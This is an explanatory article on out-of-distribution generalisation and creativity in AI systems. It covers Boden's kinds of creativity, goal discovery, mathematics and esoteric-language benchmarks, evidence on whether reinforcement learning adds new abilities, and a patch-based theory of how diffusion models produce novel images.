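# Novelty, out-of-distribution generalisation and goal discovery in AI systems

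## What "new" means for a solution and for a goal

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to perform well on inputs or tasks that were rare or absent in its training data. Researchers have studied it for more than a decade, at first mostly for practical reasons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a medical model that moves from one hospital to another. As language models began to write software, prove theorems and propose experiments, researchers began to ask more broadly whether an AI system can produce a solution that its training data did not contain, or an objective that nobody gave it, and how an observer could tell. Some of the disagreement about the answer arises because people use "new" in different senses.

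We can think of the model as a cook who learned her trade in one London restaurant, from its recipe book, and knows nothing about food from anywhere else.

### How a model learns, and what lies outside its training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, describe the mechanics. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the tokens that came before. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

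p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Training adjusts the model's billions of parameters to make the texts in the training set as probable as possible. To write, the program draws the next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. A shorter stage of reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, people or automatic checks score them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training (this stage and anything else done after the initial training) and from extra computation during use. The cook learned in a similar way. She read the recipe book until she could guess the next line of any recipe in it, then served customers and made more of whatever they finished.

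A model's *training distribution* is the range of examples it learned from and how often each kind occurred. An input or task is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is rare or absent in that distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the inputs and Y is the correct outputs, and as OOD when the two distributions differ.

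The idea of an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is hard to apply to a language model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give two reasons. First, training has several stages with different data, so a coding request in an odd format can be ordinary for the first stage's data but unusual for the data used to teach the model to follow instructions. They therefore define OOD relative to a stage: an input is OOD when its probability under that stage's data falls below a chosen threshold. Second, developers often don't release their training data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) had already noted, in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, that if a test relies on made-up words, nobody without access to the training data can be sure the words were missing from it. They use "assumed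 shift" for a difference between training and test data that researchers suppose but never verify.

One way to be more certain that an input is out of distribution (OOD) is to train a small model from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no typing errors. A story with typos is almost certainly OOD for a model trained only on this corpus. However, this setup is much less realistic, since the models people argue about have trained on much of the web.

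### Changed inputs, changed rules, new combinations

Suppose a customer orders grilled sea bass from a cook who has only grilled trout. The right way to cook the fish is the same even though the fish is different. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, which means that P(X), the mix of inputs, changes while P(Y | X), the rule that links an input to its correct output, stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of a dog in front of grass. The correct label is still "dog" when the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background.

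Now move the cook to Atlanta. A customer orders biscuits, a word she has read on hundreds of order tickets, and she brings out something flat, sweet and crisp. The customer wanted soft bread to eat with gravy. The input is the same as ever and the correct output differs, which is *concept shift*: P(Y | X) has changed. Hupkes and colleagues use the phrase "it doesn't run", a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. (Their own name for this is "label shift", which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reserves for a change in how common each answer is.)

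The cook needed more information, and more skill would not have helped her. Hupkes and colleagues remark that when the same example has contradictory answers in training and in testing, it is unclear what good generalisation would be. Writing "Atlanta" on the ticket would turn the changed rule into a changed input, which a cook who had read more widely could handle. A prompt gives a language model this kind of information, which is one reason a single model can do so many tasks.

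In the third case, the parts are familiar but their combination is new. The cook can braise, and she can prepare a quince, but no recipe in her book braises a quince. Hupkes and colleagues, following an older definition, describe this skill as systematically recombining learned elements to produce the correct output for new inputs built from them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) studies it with a toy task. One operation moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that APPL becomes NCCY. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns NCCY into CCYN. The experimenters can then test a model on operations identical to those in training, on a new sequence of trained operations, on a sequence that is only partly familiar, or on one that is entirely unfamiliar. This lets them control how far the test is from the training data. OMEGA, a benchmark of mathematics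 problems, grades distance in a related way.

Whether braised quince counts as OOD also depends on whether we compare single examples or whole tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) looks at whole tasks. A model may handle every new example of a task like those it trained on and still fail at a different kind of task, so a good score on unseen examples doesn't show that the model will generalise to other tasks.

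### New to whom

A cook in Atlanta stirs chocolate into a chilli sauce. She has never heard of anyone doing this, although cooks in Mexico have done it for centuries.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (2004), the philosopher Margaret Boden calls an idea P-creative, for "psychological", if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and H-creative, for "historical", if so far as anyone knows nobody had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit, provided no adult gave her the parts of the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) makes the same point about Newton, whose calculus would be creative even if Leibniz had invented it first, because Newton did not copy it.

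For a model, "new to the individual" roughly means "absent from the training data". Novelty can also be judged relative to the evaluator. Benedek (2026), in *Creativity*, notes that what people consider novel depends on the time, the culture and the evaluator's background. For example, the chocolate may astonish a diner in Atlanta but be familiar to one in Puebla.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, define novelty relative to a reference distribution, P_ref(x, y), which specifies how common a question-answer pair is in a chosen source of text. The less probable the pair, the more novel it is. The source might be a training corpus, a body of human writing or the model's own earlier output, so the same answer can be new relative to one source and old relative to another. The paper measures novelty as the share of four-item sequences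 in a text that never occur in the Pile, a public training corpus. This share is objective and easy to compute, but it measures wording, so an old idea in new words scores higher than a new theorem in textbook phrases.

Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new to all of history, and the second kind is a subset of the first. An idea that nobody has had before can't have been in the training data, so solving a problem that experts had left open is better evidence against copying than any count of word sequences, unless the solution had already appeared, unnoticed, in an old journal. But historically new results can be easy to produce. Probably nobody has ever multiplied a given pair of forty-digit numbers, yet any calculator program that handles enough digits can do it.

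### Why a random dish is not a creative one

A cook who chooses ingredients by rolling dice over the pantry list might get sardines, custard powder and cloves. No restaurant serves that combination because it would taste bad.

Most psychologists accept the *standard definition* of creativity, which requires both novelty and usefulness (some prefer "effectiveness" or "value"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the need for both with a meaningless string of letters and Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". A user who flattens a language model's probabilities, so that unlikely tokens come up more often, can push its text as far from the training data as he likes, but the text will stop making sense.

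A creativity score therefore has to combine originality and quality, and the choice of formula matters. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of the two, Wang, Huang and colleagues multiply novelty by quality, and Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean. With originality 1 and quality 0, the sardine custard scores 0 under all three formulas but would score 0.5 under a plain average.

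A creative product can be useful in this sense without being good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Paisley Livingston requires only that it be an effective means to its intended end, so a clever fraud can count as creative.

Boden adds surprise to the definition and sorts creativity by the kind of surprise it causes. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in the chocolate sauce or physicists' comparison of the atom to the solar system. Boden insists that this differs from shaking marbles in a bag, because the ideas need some intelligible link before anyone will value the result. The cook's bitter chocolate softens the heat of the chilli, whereas nothing connects the sardines to the custard.

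*Exploratory* creativity works inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own rules. Players exhausted the space of noughts and crosses long ago, but chess still has room to explore. The cook is exploring when she devises a pie that nobody has baked but that follows every rule of her old restaurant's pies. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key, and Lobachevsky dropped Euclid's fifth axiom. The cook might drop the rule that cooking needs heat and cure raw fish in lime juice.

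The fish in the last example breaks the rules of a London restaurant but follows those of Peruvian cooking exactly, so whether it counts as transformation depends on where one draws the space. For the same reason, two people can agree on every fact about an AI system's output and still disagree about whether the system explored a space or transformed it.

Boden thought computers could change their own rules, and she described evolutionary programs that do so at random. She considered these changes relatively easy to make. The hard part was defining a good result clearly enough for the program to do the selecting, and in the computer art of the time a person usually did it instead. Where the standard is clear, as in the design of some molecules, the program can apply it automatically. Such an automatic check is called a *verifier*.

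### Three things called goal discovery

So far, somebody has always given the AI system its goal. "Goal discovery" can refer to three quite different activities, and a system might be good at one and very bad at the others.

*Goal inference* means working out an objective that someone else set but did not state. Suppose a customer sends back three dishes without saying why. The cook notices that all three contained cream, guesses that this was the problem, and makes a fourth dish without it. The guess can be wrong because the customer has a particular objection in mind. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games that come without instructions, tests this ability.

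Choosing *subgoals* is different because the goal is already given. If a customer wants dinner for forty at eight o'clock, the cook might decide to start the stock at noon and borrow a second oven. The customer never mentioned an oven, but whether borrowing one is sensible depends on the dinner they asked for. Software agents built on language models routinely choose subgoals in this way. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe systems that break a programming job into smaller problems, run tests and return the code once it meets the requirements.

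*Goal generation* means proposing and pursuing an objective that nobody assigned. For example, the cook spends her day off finding out whether bread will rise on the wild yeast from grape skins. She has no customer to satisfy, so an observer has to judge the goal itself, and can use the same criteria as for a solution, which are whether it is new relative to some reference and whether it is worth anything. A goal can be self-chosen without meeting either criterion. If the cook spent her day off making banana bread, she would have chosen that goal herself, but it would be a very ordinary one.

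There is no sharp line between choosing subgoals and generating goals. An owner who tells the cook to "make the place better" has only nominally set a goal, because the cook still has to decide what would count as better. Such decisions can matter more than the work that follows. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Einstein and Infeld, who wrote that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it. Franceschelli and Musolesi doubt that present agents do much of this formulating. Some reinforcement learning methods reward a system for visiting unfamiliar states, but designers built in that reward, and the two regard it as a synthetic substitute for an interest in the task. Their doubt is partly about motive. Whether a system generates goals in the sense above is a narrower question, which its behaviour can help to answer.

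### The recombination objection

Sceptics hold that a language model can only recombine what it was trained on. In Franceschelli and Musolesi's careful version of this view, a language model is a probability model of human language, and everything it produces is a sample from that model. It can therefore explore existing conceptual spaces up to their edges, but it cannot change them. The two also argue that letting an agent write its own tools does not help, because the same model writes the tools.

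Franceschelli and Musolesi borrow three terms to describe what current agents can and cannot do. If the cook has recipes for roasting a joint at 160 and at 200 degrees, trying 180 is interpolation and trying 220 is extrapolation. Varying the air pressure in the oven, which no recipe mentions, would be *hyperpolation*, a step along a dimension that the examples do not have. They say current agents can interpolate and extrapolate but cannot hyperpolate, which they consider essential to transformational creativity. When GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics, they classified it as extrapolation. They wrote this before the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

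The usual reply to the objection that models only recombine what they have learned is that people do too. If building from learned parts means a model can't produce anything new, then neither can a cook who combines chocolate and chilli for the first time. Benedek describes how people generate ideas by searching memory and recombining its elements. Boden, in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), held that creativity is an aspect of normal intelligence and that AI can model all three of the forms she identified.

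This reply rebuts the claim that recombination is in itself uncreative, but it does not show that models recombine as well as people do, or that they can reach every result people can. The stronger objection, and the one worth testing, is that people can reach some results that no system built on a language model can.

For a model to produce a good and unlikely text in practice, the text must be probable enough to turn up in a reasonable number of attempts, and someone must recognise its value. Giving every token some probability, however small, is not enough, since that gives some probability to every possible text, Lobachevsky's geometry included. Reinforcement learning can raise the odds of finding such a text. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow for this, since their claim holds unless later training has pushed the model away from the human patterns it first learned. That exception applies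 more widely every year because so much recent progress comes from post-training.

A system also doesn't have to find everything inside the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that some inputs need information or exact computation that no practical change to a model's parameters could supply, and that a system with search, tools and checks can handle some of these inputs. They admit that their formal statement of this is true by construction, but it still distinguishes what a model can do alone from what it can do with a verifier and many attempts. The sceptic's case is much stronger against the model alone.

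The objection lacks an agreed test. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity an open problem, possibly an unsolvable one. Without a test, anyone who holds the objection can defend it against any result by reclassifying the result. Franceschelli and Musolesi do name some achievements that would count against their view, including a new programming paradigm and a novel non-Euclidean geometry.

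## Tests on mathematics and programming languages far from the training data

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so some researchers train an open model further on their own problems and then test it on different ones. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics in *OMEGA*. They based three kinds of test on Boden's three kinds of creativity, so their results are relevant to the claim that models can explore and recombine but cannot transform.

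### OMEGA

OMEGA's problems come from 40 templates in arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. Each template is a question with gaps, and a program fills the gaps and computes the answer. In one template, the model must find the rank of a matrix whose entries the program fills in. Each template also has a measure of complexity, such as the size of the matrix. Because each template calls for one method, the researchers know which method a set of training problems teaches.

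In the exploratory tests, the model trains on simple problems from a template and is then tested on harder ones from the same template. For example, it learns to count the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, and is then tested on a twelve-sided figure.

The compositional tests require two skills that the model practised separately. It might train on finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. (Both are multiples of x² + 1, which is the answer.)

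In the transformative tests, the method from training becomes impractically slow. One training problem asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which the model can solve by taking each possible number of c's in turn. The test asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases grows with n, so it is much quicker to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter.

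Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning (RL) to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with 1,000 training problems for each setting. Exploratory performance improved unevenly. On logic puzzles, the model started at 30% and gained 61 percentage points on puzzles as hard as those in training and 53 on harder ones. In geometry, it started below 15% and gained 31 points at the training difficulty and 8 on harder problems. Gains shrank as problems got harder. For highest common factors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

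Training the model on separate skills did little to improve its performance on problems that combined them. Its score rose from 13% to about 80% on problems with rotated polygons and from 6% to 22% on pattern matching, but most combined problems showed gains of around six points or less. Problems that combined common factors with polynomial roots showed no gain. The two best combinations gained 7.5 and 15 points, but most of that improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced either skill with a neighbouring one.

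After training, accuracy on the transformative problems was often 0%. It rose by ten points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method on variants where it happened to work. For matrix rank, training raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on transformative ones from 70% to 40%. The model may have started applying the method it had practised to problems it used to solve another way.

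These results come from a small model and a short training run. "Transformative" is also used loosely here, since the subtraction trick is standard in combinatorics textbooks and was probably in Qwen's training data. The test measures whether a model will drop the method it was just trained to use, and passing would not show that it can invent a method new to mathematics.

The team also tested four of the strongest models of early 2025 without further training: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four scored close to 100% on the simplest problems and fell towards zero on the most complex. One reason may be that models guess more as problems get harder. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, explicit calculation fell from about 65% of the written reasoning to under 40% as the matrices grew, and guesses about the answer took up more of it. The calculations it did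 make were usually right.

### EsoLang-Bench

Mathematics is so common on the web that it is hard to build a fair test of unfamiliar material from it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses programming languages that people invented as jokes or puzzles and that hardly anyone writes. Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. Befunge-98 programs run in any direction across a two-dimensional grid. A Whitespace program contains only spaces, tabs and line breaks, a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. GitHub has 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare. AI companies also have no commercial reason to train models on these languages.

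All five languages can in principle compute anything that Python can, so the researchers could set the same 80 tasks in each. The tasks range from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program counts as correct only if it produces exactly the expected output on six test inputs. The best of the models solved all 80 tasks when writing in Python or JavaScript.

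In the *EsoLang-Bench* results of March 2026, the best model scored 3.8% across the unusual languages. A revision in May tested newer models with five prompting methods. Every prompt included the language's documentation. Some added three solved examples. Others allowed up to five rounds of revision, using either the error messages alone, comments from a second copy of the model, or a team of planner, coder and critic. Befunge-98 produced the highest scores:

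| Model | Documentation only | Three examples | Error messages | Second copy comments | Planner, coder, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini-high | 6.2% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The best score by any method was 6.2% in Brainfuck, 2.5% in Shakespeare, 1.2% in Unlambda and 0% in Whitespace. Every solved task came from the easiest of the four levels. Providing solved examples raised scores by an average of 0.8 points.

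Unfamiliarity only partly explains the models' mistakes, because these languages are also awkward by design. A programmer who knew Brainfuck perfectly would still make mistakes sorting a list with its eight commands. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) therefore tested models with a harness, the software around a model that lets it edit files and run programs. Agents could test their code without limit before making up to three submissions per task.

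GPT-5.4 xhigh now solved 79 of the 80 Brainfuck tasks, up from 5 at best before. It averaged 99.7% over four languages (the researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow). Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. In one task, Opus wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck that passed every test. Its instructions did not suggest this approach. When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 to 29 and Opus's from 64 to 27.

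Sharma and colleagues report that describing the strategy in words hardly helped weaker agents. Giving them a small library of working helper code raised Sonnet's Brainfuck score from 12 to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Haiku's only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently needed working code more than an explanation of the strategy.

The low scores in May therefore reflected what a model could do in a few attempts without tools, and were a poor guide to what it could do with a computer. The clearest example is Whitespace, where GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% with no new training, so scarce training data can't be the whole reason for the zero. The generators also let the models do much of the work in Python, which they know extremely well. Programmers have long used programs to write other programs, but the agents found for themselves that the technique suited an unfamiliar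 problem.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

OMEGA's model improved at the skills it practised. RL might have given it new abilities, or only made it more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. An ordinary score can't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts looks the same as one that never solves it.

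Researchers therefore use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one problem, they collect n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a problem and two are right. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three answers, and 56 of them contain no right answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Pass@1 is 20%. A benchmark score is the average pass@k over its problems.

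Suppose the base model (the model before RL) solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After RL, it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other, so pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%. But with 32 attempts per problem, the base model has about a 97% chance of solving each one (1 − 0.9³²), while the trained model can still solve only one of them. Pass@32 therefore falls from about 97% to 50%.

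Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On a set of competition problems, 450 steps of RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%. On a 30-question exam, the base model solved 23 questions at least once, and an RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. They concluded that RL made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but also made it lose some others.

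Lucky guesses could have inflated the base model's score, so the team read its reasoning on 25 questions that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one answer had sound reasoning. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems.

A proposed explanation is that RL can only reinforce answers the model already produces. A common version of RL generates several answers to the same problem and compares their scores. If every answer fails, the scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did let it solve problems it couldn't solve before, so its size was not the obstacle.

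The evidence that RL adds little is stronger than the evidence that it removes abilities. When Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same competition problems, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. The clear drop in scores came with longer training.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample to the claim that RL can't extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. The team adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a written notation for the factories and made new puzzles, so no model could have trained on either. A small model, Qwen3-4B, failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles from one family. Those 12,800 failures imply an average success rate of no more than about one in 4,000.

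Standard RL made no progress, for the reason Yue and colleagues give. So the team first rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more steps. Then its success rate rose sharply, eventually reaching 100%.

Within a realistic number of attempts, the trained model could write programs that the base model could not, although the base model may have given those programs some tiny probability all along. The trained model relied on people to design the partial credit that led it to them. When Sun and colleagues tested trained models on programs that simulate bouncing balls, the models did well on harder and recombined versions but remained weak on transformative ones.

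Researchers also disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills. OMEGA suggests that it mostly can't. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models do acquire new skills during RL by composing old ones.

Much of the difference may depend on whether the model has practised combining sub-problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL on chains of three to five sub-problems worked well if the model had already seen examples that combined two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each sub-problem separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

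*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on two-part problems and tested them on three-part ones. The smallest of the four models reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% under ordinary RL, and the largest reached 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. The second finding is consistent with the poor results in OMEGA, where the model had been trained only on separate skills.

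In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and calculations with unfamiliar structures, but they remained unreliable on some lopsided structures.

None of these teams knew everything their base models had been trained on. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a model from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols. RL that rewarded only the correct final answer then enabled the model to solve problems held out of training.

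*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, November 2026) described a different kind of failure. Pang and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B a function's code and an output, and asked for two inputs that would produce that output. For instance, if a function replaces each digit by its remainder after division by five, an output of 2 could have come from 2 or 7. RL taught the model to reason backwards through the code, which it did in 85% of its answers, and its accuracy on unseen functions of similar difficulty reached about 90%. On the three hardest tests, it reasoned backwards less than half the time and otherwise tried whole strings of digits one after another. When inputs and outputs had different lengths, accuracy fell to 6%.

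Pang and Wang then mixed in training problems with only one possible input. These problems were no harder overall and looked less like the test, but the model nearly doubled its use of backward reasoning and scored much higher on the hard problems. The first model had already learned a good method through RL but abandoned it on the problems where it was most useful. A model that scores low on distant problems may therefore lack the necessary ability, or it may have the ability and not use it.

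### Whether training can reward a new question

*Creativity in Machine Learning*, by Mihaela van der Schaar's lab at the University of Cambridge, makes a broader argument. The lab accepts that AI models can recombine ideas and search deeply for solutions to a defined problem, but argues that they struggle with transformational creativity, by which it means the ability to revise the problem itself. It attributes this to the objectives developers train models on and to the way training optimises for them.

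The argument is plausible because initial training rewards a model for matching human text, and RL of the kind described above rewards it for passing a check that somebody chose beforehand. If a model replied that the question was based on a mistake and proposed a better one, the check would give the reply a score of zero, however good the new question was.

The weak transformative results in OMEGA and the bouncing-ball tests seem to support the van der Schaar Lab's argument, but they don't test its central claim because they concern new methods for a fixed problem. Training can reward a new method whenever it raises the score, as it did with Manufactoria. Opus also changed its method when it turned to Python, but its task stayed the same. None of these experiments gave a model credit for revising the question, so they can't show whether one could learn to. Most of the RL experiments also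 used models far smaller than those behind the mathematical proofs of 2026.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

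The cutoff date keeps the answer out of the training data, provided the data are clean. Keeping them clean is difficult because a scan of a Victorian textbook may include a modern preface, and library catalogues misdate books. Teaching the model to answer questions could also introduce later physics if the people writing the examples know it or the models writing them were trained on it. There is far less text from before 1912 than today's large models train on, so the system might fail simply because it had too little training data.

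Such a system would still have many relevant results to work from. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the system could check its own theory against that figure. It would also find Einstein's 1911 paper on the bending of starlight, which is misleading because it predicted only about half the correct angle.

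The wording of the request would matter too. If a researcher asked for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, the system would still have to solve a very hard problem, but the researcher would have supplied the question that Einstein had to recognise as important. To test transformational creativity in the van der Schaar Lab's sense, the researcher would have to ask something much vaguer, such as what was wrong with physics.

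Success on clean data would be very strong evidence that a system can go beyond its training data. Failure would be weaker evidence that it can't, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed.

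## How image generators produce images absent from their training data

The experiments in the last section measured how much models' outputs can differ from their training data. For some small image generators, researchers can also explain how the model produces new images, precisely enough to predict individual ones.

### Making an image by removing noise

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are *diffusion models*. To train one, a program takes a training image y, which is a list of pixel values, and mixes it with random noise:

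x = √a · y + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a runs from 1 (a clean image) down to 0 (pure noise). A neural network receives the noisy image x and predicts the noise in it, and training reduces the network's average squared error. To make an image, the program starts with pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats. In the version described here, only the starting noise is random, so the same starting noise always gives the same image.

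The network also estimates the *score function* when it predicts the noise. The score is ∇ log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of noisy images at a given noise level. It points in the direction of pixel changes that increases this density fastest. The best possible noise prediction equals the score times −√(1 − a), so removing the predicted noise moves the image towards more probable ones.

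For a finite training set, the exact score has a simple formula:

score(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · (√a · yᵢ − x) / (1 − a)

Each training image yᵢ pulls the noisy image x towards a faded copy of yᵢ. The pull is weighted by wᵢ(x), the probability that x is yᵢ plus noise, and the weights add up to 1. As x moves towards a training image, that image's weight rises and its pull strengthens. Soon one training image has nearly all the weight, and the process ends in a copy of it.

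A network that learned the score of its training set perfectly could therefore never make a new image. "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize," the physicist Giulio Biroli says in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*. Diffusion models do make new images, so something must keep them from learning the score perfectly.

### Mosaics of training patches

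Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the new images to two limits of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over the whole image. One is *locality*, which means that the network computes the change to each pixel from only a patch around it. The other is *translation equivariance*, which means that the network applies the same rule at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

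They worked out the best score function that a network with both limits could learn. At a pixel p, it is:

score(x, p) = Σₖ wₖ(patch around p) · (√a · cₖ − xₚ) / (1 − a)

This is the earlier formula with patches in place of whole images. The sum covers the patches at every position in every training image. Here xₚ is the current value of pixel p, cₖ is the central pixel of training patch k, and wₖ is the probability that the patch around p is training patch k plus noise. Each pixel's value moves towards the central pixels of the training patches that its surroundings most resemble.

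Distant pixels have separate weights, so they can follow different training images. This produces a mosaic in which every pixel equals the centre of the training patch closest to its surroundings. The mosaic depends on locality, because a network with equivariance alone could only produce shifted copies of training images. Without equivariance, a local network could still make mosaics, but each patch would have to stay where it was in the original image.

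Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. If black is −1, white is +1 and S is the sum of the nine pixels in a patch, the weight on white is:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−2√a · S / (1 − a)))

Suppose a = 0.64 and the nine pixels average 0.05, slightly lighter than mid-grey. Then S = 0.45 and w = 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The central pixel now moves towards a much lighter value, 0.88 × 0.8 − 0.12 × 0.8, or about 0.61. As the patch gets lighter, w rises further and the pixel ends up white. Elsewhere in the same image, a patch that averages −0.05 turns black. The exact score instead depends on one sum over the whole image, so it would turn every pixel the same colour.

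In a finished image, each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. A single white pixel on a black background fails this condition. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy it, if the image's left and right edges are treated as adjacent. In an image 32 pixels wide, two training images can yield about 4.9 million patterns of such stripes alone.

### Predicting the images of trained networks

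To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two finished images pixel by pixel. The patch size shrinks as the image forms, down to 3 × 3 at the end, so they had to fit it to each network, but they took nothing else from the trained networks.

The experiments tested two network designs on images 32 pixels square. The ResNet could use at most 17 × 17 pixels at a time, while the U-Net could use the whole image. The table gives the median r² between predicted and actual outputs over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column shows how well the exact score, which always copies a training image, predicted the same outputs.

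| Training images | Network | Patch theory | Exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | U-Net | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | U-Net | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
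| Faces (CelebA) | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.55 |

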